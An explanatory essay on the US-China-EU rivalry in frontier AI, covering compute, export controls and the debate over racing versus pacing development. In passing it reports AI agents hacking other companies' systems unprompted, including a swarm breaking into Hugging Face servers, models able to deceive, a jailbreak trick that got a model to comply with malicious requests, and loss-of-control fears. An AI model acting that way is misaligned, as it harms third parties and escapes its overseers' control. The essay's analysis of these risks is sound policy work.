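# The United States, China and the European Union in frontier AI: rivalry, proposals to slow down, and the prospects of a third alternative

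## The three contenders and the terms of the debate

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They answer questions, solve mathematical problems, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them, while the European Union is a large market but makes few of its own. Politicians in Washington and Beijing treat the technology as a source of wealth and military strength, and each country's fear of the other has become the most common objection to proposals to slow AI development.

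### What it takes to make a frontier model

A model of this kind is a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Developers then train it further, for instance on graded answers to problems. The finished model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run many copies at once.

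*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the technical inputs to AI as data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people needed to produce and combine them. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia processor that the industry uses as a standard unit of compute. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

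Most of the money therefore goes on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $6.8 billion paid for computing. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that published its accounts when it sold shares in Hong Kong, spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, and $192 million of that was compute. The proportions are similar and the sums are not: even doubled to cover a full year, Z.ai's budget comes to about a fifteenth of Anthropic's. (China's bigger technology groups are much richer than Z.ai.)

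*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that about 10 percent of it went to final training runs, which produce the models customers use. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. A competitor that can see which ideas worked may skip much of the experimenting and get the same results for less money. If so, final runs should take up a larger share of followers' compute. The share was 23 percent at MiniMax, a Chinese company, but 12 percent at Z.ai, also Chinese, which is close to OpenAI's figure. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the point.

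People often confuse two measures of the distance between leader and follower. The lag is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If a Chinese model in December matched the best American model from May, the lag would be seven months. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It could be shorter than the lag, because the follower copies proven methods, or longer, if the next step needs more chips than the follower can get. Estimating how long the United States could safely pause requires the catch-up time, which is much harder to measure than the lag.

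Compute is the easiest input for a state to withhold. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons. Large-scale training is detectable, because it needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, because they are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over, whereas data, algorithms and trained weights are easy to copy. Officials can count chips and calculate their performance. Finally, very few companies control the key steps of production. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns on silicon. A government with influence over any of these companies can obstruct every company further down the supply chain.

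The same paper gives the main reservations. Better algorithms get more out of each chip, and restrictions give the excluded country a reason to smuggle, find workarounds or build its own supply chain. There are examples of all of these in China. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) says Chinese developers are close to their American rivals probably because of a mixture of efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

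### How each contender is organised

In the United States, private companies pay for frontier AI and decide what to build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the laboratories behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train the best-known models, and the big cloud companies own much of the hardware. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. A build-out is a large, fast expansion of compute and AI research. It is private when companies fund and direct it, as in the United States, and public when a government does.

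The federal government acts mainly through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips, chip-making machines or remote computing to other countries. The United States has applied them to AI chips bound for China since 2022. The Trump administration loosened them in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a powerful chip though no longer Nvidia's best. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips there in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the rules on physical shipment did not cover. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule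 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres anywhere in the world if those centres provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

The government has been more hands-off at home. The administration's 2025 AI action plan described "a race to achieve global dominance" and proposed rolling back regulation, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). Chan told Congress in April 2026 that managing AI's risks was still largely left to the private sector. Two months later, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models.

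China's frontier developers are also companies that compete fiercely with one another. They range from giants such as Alibaba to start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The state sets the direction through national plans, including the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the more recent AI Plus programme. AI Plus aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and to create a "fully AI-powered" society by 2035. State spending and urgency are most visible in chips, where Chan compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market reached nearly 41 percent in 2025; before 2023, Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more.

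Good chips are still scarce in China, mainly because ASML may not sell its EUV machines there. Chinese factories produce their most advanced chips with older equipment, exposing the same layer several times, so fewer of the chips work and each one costs more. Beijing has sometimes added to the shortage. DW cites a Reuters report that in January 2026 customs officials were telling Chinese companies not to buy the H200, apparently to protect the drive for self-sufficiency. Chinese developers have responded to the shortage with distillation and with designs that activate only part of the network for each piece of text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns against their models. Chan thinks these campaigns are serious but do not fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese researchers also publish original work that their American peers respect.

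Chinese companies also release many of their models with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Most leading American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's own service. Open release has won Chinese developers users around the world, including in Silicon Valley, though it earns them less revenue. It also complicates proposals for restraint, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

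The European Union has 27 member states, a large market and a common law on AI. The AI Act puts stricter duties on systems that could do more harm to people, and it applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. But the Union lacks developers on the American or Chinese scale. *AI power play*, a Euronews analysis by Batista Cabanas and Heinz from January 2026, counted 40 foundation models (large models on which others build products) from the United States, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. These counts don't measure quality, but Europe also trails in investment, with $7–8 billion a year of venture capital for AI in the EU against $60–70 billion in the United States. American providers hold around 72 percent of the European cloud market. The EU's single market is also still fragmented, and start-ups face different enforcement, data practices and investors from country to country.

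Two European companies complicate this picture. Mistral, in Paris, is the only European developer of general-purpose models widely known abroad. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which neither superpower can do without. But pressure from the first Trump administration led to the ban on selling them to China, which leaves some doubt about whether Europe or the United States controls access to them. European governments increasingly speak of AI sovereignty, a state's or region's ability to keep using and directing AI when foreign suppliers or governments object. The larger EU members share that concern with Japan, South Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom and India. These are middle powers, states with substantial wealth or technology that cannot match the United States or China in AI.

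### Slowing, pausing and "superintelligence"

A slowdown is any deliberate cut in the speed at which frontier models improve. A pause is a slowdown in which frontier capability stops advancing for a time. For example, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capability has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Rules that cut the rise to seven points a year would be a slowdown, and rules that held it at zero for a year would be a pause, even if companies kept selling their existing models and studying how to make them safe. Postponing a product launch is not necessarily either, because the company can keep improving the model internally.

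"Superintelligence" now has two meanings. Researchers use it for AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, which does not yet exist. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This definition would include a program that suggests films. When the Commerce Department announced the November export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the "super intelligence (SI) chips" were therefore the same data-centre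 processors as before. The White House reported that Xi Jinping had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A promise by the two presidents about "super intelligence" may thus concern ordinary software, while a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence uses the older meaning.

Much of the case for slowing down rests on the older meaning and on the fear of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Some people in the industry share this worry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of systems a thousand times smarter than they are.

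According to the central argument, slower development would give developers and governments more time to find dangerous faults and learn to control AI, which may be safer for everyone, in China as much as in America. But a country that slows down alone does not slow its rival. It may be overtaken, and would then face the same dangers from someone else's AI, along with a stronger adversary. So each side may press on even if both would prefer that everyone slowed down.

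Political scientists call a closely related problem the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and provoke it to respond. An American build-out meant as insurance against China may look to Beijing like a bid for dominance. China's drive for its own chips, which Beijing can present as protection against American controls, looks to Washington like a reason to tighten those controls. How hard it is for the two governments to escape this cycle depends on facts such as how far apart they are in AI and whether either could detect cheating by the other.

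The rivalry took its present form in under a decade. China published its national AI plan in 2017, the United States cut off China's access to the best chips in October 2022, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released an app that came close to ChatGPT on key tests at a fraction of the cost. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, most recently in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the mood there was warm but the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

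## The case for building faster to keep the American lead

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day, President Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

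Politicians rarely set this position out in full. Pieced together from what they and their allies have said, it has four premises:

1. Frontier AI will decide which country has the greater economic and military power.
2. China will go on developing it whatever the United States does.
3. The American lead is thin enough to lose.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of haste.

If all four are true, an American slowdown gives up power without improving safety. The argument needs all four. Someone who thinks China might stop if America did, for example, has a reason to favor negotiating before speeding up.

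### Who holds the position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that China getting ahead was the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*).

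House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if the government starts to regulate AI development, "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", and said that companies wanting to slow down should do it themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Both remarks assume that China will carry on regardless. Yet in the same exchange about a moratorium, he said he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another" on AI, which would make little sense if nothing could influence China's course.

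Mark Zuckerberg makes the fullest recent version of this case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He writes that competitors copy AI innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and that a policy delaying American releases by a single month could put American leadership at risk. He wants power plants and data centres built faster, export controls kept in place and fewer restrictions on the data American developers may train on. He also states the fourth premise explicitly, writing that he is almost sure falling behind would harm national security more, and for longer, than any particular problem that arises during AI development.

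Zuckerberg is more flexible than Johnson, though. He allows that taking extra time over new risks may lead to safer solutions if American laboratories get more than a few months ahead, so his objection to delay depends heavily on the size of the lead. Meta would also be among the companies hurt by any rule that held up releases. Garekar (2026) noted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies have dismissed calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. Companies that want to go fast can just as easily be suspected of self-interest.

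Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made this case at length in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and expected that huge numbers of copies would then automate the research and soon produce superintelligence. He argued that superintelligence might, in a year or two, open a military gap like that of the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own.

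Aschenbrenner also had a safety argument for racing. A country that is two years ahead can spend some months making a dangerous system safe and still keep its lead, but a two-month lead is too short for that. So he thought America should hurry now to have the option of slowing down later. Zuckerberg makes a weaker version of this argument, while Johnson and Bessent do not mention it in the remarks quoted above.

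### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's alternative to a slowdown is oversight that the companies run themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single, deliberately light-touch page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text mentions the possibility of later "laws or regulations".

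In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg described layers of oversight: companies set up internal controls and review their own risks, outside auditors and evaluators check them, and the boards of directors independently review the auditors' reports.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House,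 quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This responds to incidents earlier in the year in which AI models broke into other companies' systems.

An audit's value depends on the auditor, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules. A larger limitation is that none of the commitments published in December caps a model's capabilities or how quickly a company may improve them. People who accept the four premises see the lack of a cap as the accord's merit. Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

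A week before the signing, Bessent had insisted on that responsibility, telling the AI companies "we cannot absolve you" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The threat of liability might slow a cautious company more than anything in the accord. Further rules look unlikely soon. The task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and AFP's headline describes its purpose: *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

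### How a short lead could become a decisive one

In its modest sense, "whoever wins AI wins" means that AI will add a great deal to a country's wealth and military strength over the coming decades, as electricity did. Few people in this debate deny that. The case against even a short delay needs a stronger sense, in which a lead of months at the right moment becomes an advantage that the loser can never reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely.

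*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues against racing but lays out the routes to such an advantage fairly. The most important is AI that speeds up AI research. Better systems help engineers build still better ones, which help more, and the same feedback can occur in chip design and production. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering, which Rendall and colleagues think is arguably an early stage of this process.

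If AI sped up AI research, a small lead would become more valuable. Suppose two countries are improving their models at the same speed, one is six months ahead, and AI assistants triple the speed of research once they reach a certain level of capability. In the six months before the follower reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in eighteen. The lag is still six months, but the difference in capability is now three times as large. If research keeps accelerating, the difference keeps growing.

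In an extreme case Zuckerberg describes, a self-improving AI system could, in theory, make itself efficient enough to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. A system running on 1 percent of the world's AI compute would then match all the rest combined. He warns that any laboratory that doesn't give its AI a substantial share of compute for improving itself will fall behind. He proposes that companies build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while people still direct most of the total towards their own goals. A government could see the same arithmetic as a reason to build such a system before its rivals do.

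Cyber operations are another route. The country with the better AI might break into an opponent's military networks and stay hidden there, so that the opponent entered a crisis unaware that its communications were compromised. Models had already hacked other companies on at least three occasions by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Whether such hacking would be decisive is less clear, because defenders can use AI too. Zuckerberg writes that one person with the only superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had such a system, software would become safer than it is today. The advantage would therefore last only until the other side had comparable tools and had used them to repair its systems.

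The last route is the hardest, and every claim about world domination depends on it. China and the United States deter each other because each could retaliate after a nuclear attack with the submarines and mobile launchers that survived. If one side had an AI that could locate those forces, or run a missile defence that stopped every missile, it could threaten the other without fear of nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner imagined sensor networks that could find the quietest submarines, and swarms of tiny drones sabotaging nuclear forces.

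### Fearon's doubts

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes this last step in *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution* (2025). As Rendall and colleagues summarise his view, countermeasures could defeat such schemes and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome.

This is plausible because an attacker has to destroy or intercept nearly everything at once, without a rehearsal. A single surviving submarine can devastate several cities, so the defender needs only a few survivors. Adding launchers, decoys and noise also costs the defender less than it costs the attacker to be confident of overcoming them. Fearon and other sceptics point out that even a brilliant idea has to be procured and produced. A perfect interceptor would protect nobody until factories had built thousands of them, and satellites would probably detect the work.

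Aschenbrenner's side can reply that a superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of. That may be true, but no one can check it in advance, and any physical method would still have to be built. Rendall and colleagues have a better reply, though it doesn't help the case for racing. They note that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike can make a state quicker to use its weapons in a crisis. America could therefore face this danger just by seeming close to a decisive advantage, even if it never gained one.

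Copying is a further difficulty. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and Zuckerberg himself assumes that rivals absorb innovations within months. If so, the American lead is easy to lose, but so is any lead won by racing. The lead can be both fragile and decisive only if AI improves so abruptly that the leader can win before rivals copy its advances. That may happen, and the feedback loop in AI research is the main reason to think it will. Without that loop, the first and third premises are hard to reconcile.

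### Ding's diffusion argument

A nuclear arsenal protects a country from invasion but not from economic decline, so Fearon's objection may not defeat an economic version of the strong claim. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenges that version in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry, raise a nation's productivity only once they have spread through the whole economy. For technologies such as electricity and computers, this usually takes decades. In his account, the country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology best, which may not be the one that invented it. Success depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular trades than on having a few brilliant laboratories.

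Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, one of the most advanced sciences of the day, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because its many mechanical engineers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across manufacturing. A century later Japan captured much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. Ding thinks the United States stayed ahead because it used computers more widely across its economy. He has also argued that observers who judge China's technological power by its inventions overrate it, because China is much weaker at spreading new technology.

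If Ding is right, a few months' lead at the frontier matters much less than a slow start on adoption. China's AI Plus programme, with its targets for factories and hospitals, already looks closer to what he recommends than to what Aschenbrenner does. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes JPMorgan analysts who judged that America still leads in capability while China competes hard on cost, openness and distribution. Some supporters of racing partly agree with Ding. Zuckerberg thinks the best way to secure American leadership is to distribute American systems widely. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Bessent has urged Congress to back more open-source American models.

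There are two serious replies to Ding. The first is that an advanced AI, unlike electricity, which needed trained electricians, could do much of the work of adapting itself to each business. That would loosen the bottleneck he identifies. The second is that a weapon can matter without spreading through an economy, as two atomic bombs did in 1945. Both replies are strong if superintelligence arrives, but much weaker if progress yields better versions of today's models, which companies still have to fit into their work and learn to trust. Ding's three cases can't show which of these futures to expect, because none of them involved a technology that could design its own successor.

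### Which premises evidence can settle

The first three premises are empirical. The first is mostly a forecast, but researchers can measure how much AI already speeds up AI research, how quickly rivals copy the results and how long new designs take to reach factories and armies. The evidence on whether China will go on regardless is indirect, since the circumstances have not yet arisen, and consists of what Beijing says, what it spends and what it has agreed to before. Rendall and colleagues think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, an American build-out could lead it to race. The thinness of the lead is the easiest premise to measure, at least if the lead means how far behind China is rather than how long it would take to catch up.

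Only part of the fourth premise can be tested. Researchers can measure how often AI systems deceive their developers or escape their controls, and whether extra months of work make them safer. But it is a question of values how much risk of a disaster for everyone is worth taking to avoid a world led by Beijing. Zuckerberg gives priority to the risk of falling behind. Fortune reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by asking why Meta or anyone else thought they could control something exponentially smarter than themselves. If no one can control it, it matters much less which country builds it first.

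## The case for slowing at home while holding China back

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to hurry first so that it could slow down later. In papers and essays from May to November 2026, Anthropic and Amodei agree that a lead is valuable because it gives time for safety work, but they want to lengthen the lead by holding China back and to start using it for that work now.

Under this plan, export controls and limits on distillation slow Chinese developers, which lengthens the American lead. Laws or agreements among companies slow American developers too, but America stays ahead as long as that delay is shorter than its lead. Developers and outside evaluators use the extra months to test models for dangerous behaviour and work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

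However, no single company can use the American lead over China to slow down on its own. Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies, and if it stopped for four months, OpenAI might overtake it long before any Chinese developer did. A longer lead over China would not reduce this domestic competition. The plan therefore needs a rule or agreement that binds all the leading American developers at once.

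### Lengthening the lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match an American laboratory's breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting AI to use faster and more widely. Anthropic thinks the US government can secure the longer lead by stopping chip smuggling, cutting off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres, tightening controls on chip-making machines and punishing distillation.

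The company argues that developers also need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, and increasingly for AI systems that do research themselves, so an advantage in chips leads to other advantages. Distillation also takes chips, so chip controls should limit copying too. The ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence, and analysts disagree about how well the controls have worked.

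In July, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the American lead at six to nine months. He said it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If he is right, copying has cut the American lead by about half. He is not a neutral judge, since he accuses Chinese companies of copying his employer's models, among others.

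Anthropic also argues that a close race is dangerous in itself. Companies with a rival just behind them feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they aren't evidence that American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful, and the paper doesn't recommend that they do.

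### Slowing American developers

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks or have it withdrawn, but the proposal would not limit the pace of development. Amodei also wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and he wanted democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries.

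On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. They wanted the means to slow development later if necessary, not an immediate slowdown, so both supporters of a joint pause with China and people who shared Amodei's views could have signed. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, saw merit in the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could theoretically stop themselves.

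Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

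He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had almost nothing to study. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

That may be right, but his point about 2023 could apply again. If the next generation of models misbehaves in ways that today's do not, studying today's models will be of limited help. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote in a reply to Coxon that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Without a plan, it is hard to say how many months would be enough.

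Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult and need government support.
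3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so his proposal is a slowdown rather than a pause. He also wants Washington to block sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises, but their presence does not slow the company down.

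Elon Musk, who supplies Anthropic with data-centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman followed with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Such statements commit the companies to little until somebody sets a limit and a date. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, noted that it is hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake, especially if they are unsure their competitors will do the same.

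In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026), the principles include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to reports on 30 November, Anthropic was holding its next model until January. Even if those reports are accurate, delaying a release does not by itself slow development.

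### What a seven-month lead can pay for

Suppose American models are seven months ahead of China's, both countries are improving theirs at the same speed, and American developers then stop for four months. If China carries on as before, America is still three months ahead when work resumes.

If the chip restrictions alarm Beijing and Chinese developers start working 50 percent faster, they would make six months' worth of progress during the American pause, cutting America's lead to one month. To catch up completely, they would have to work 75 percent faster. But if Chinese developers have been learning mostly from American models, the pause would leave them little new to copy. If their speed halved as a result, they would gain only two months, and America would still be five months ahead.

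Amodei's proposal is closer to a long period of slower progress. If American developers work at half speed for eight months, they give up the same four months of progress, and with an unchanged rival the lead again falls to three months. But China has twice as long to react, so any change in its speed has twice the effect:

| China's speed | After a four-month American pause | After eight months at half speed |
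|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | America 3 months ahead | America 3 months ahead |
| 50 percent faster | America 1 month ahead | China 1 month ahead |
| Half as fast | America 5 months ahead | America 7 months ahead |

A gentle slowdown may be riskier than a short, complete stop if the slowdown provokes China, but safer if China depends on copying. Researchers have modelled how fast China would catch up with a paused leader, but nobody has observed it.

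Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but a lead of six to nine months is too short to cover a delay of that length if China keeps going at its usual speed. Such a delay would use up even the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. To get the extra time and stay ahead, America needs China to slow down as well, either because it lacks chips or because it has agreed to. So the plan relies heavily on effective export controls and an understanding with Beijing, neither of which American companies can deliver by themselves.

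### Whether the plan is self-serving

Critics say the plan would protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complains that Anthropic can afford the staff to comply with complex rules but a ten-person start-up cannot.

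Some Chinese observers have similar suspicions. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for slower development in early June, days after it reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Restrictions on China would also weaken Chinese developers whose open-weight models compete with Claude.

A company's interest in a policy is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. The June proposal would apply only above a threshold of compute, so it would spare the ten-person start-up unless legislators set the threshold very low. It would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which could cost the company a great deal. Support from Musk and Altman is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, because although they compete with Anthropic, they too run large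 companies that would benefit from rules newcomers struggle to meet. Altman did say on the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the more practical objection that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power behind it. Amodei does want governments to require other frontier companies to have embedded evaluators. A law with penalties, enforced by people the companies had not chosen, would answer much of this objection. But the White House accord is voluntary, and the companies hire their own auditors.

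### Whether pressure makes China less willing to cooperate

Amodei wants to hold China back and, eventually, to coordinate with it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to one of his earlier essays, criticises him for ignoring the security dilemma. By stressing hostility towards China, it argues, he may help create the arms race he fears. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how Beijing would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage he wants. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports an early response from China's commerce ministry, which called the September essay proof that America seeks "technological hegemony".

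Anthropic responds that a large lead makes cooperation more likely, because it would give the United States leverage and give China more reason to bargain with a country it could not expect to overtake soon. Anthropic also denies that the controls provoked China's drive to make its own chips, pointing out that Beijing had launched its main industrial programmes years earlier. The drive did begin before the controls, but they may still have made it more urgent.

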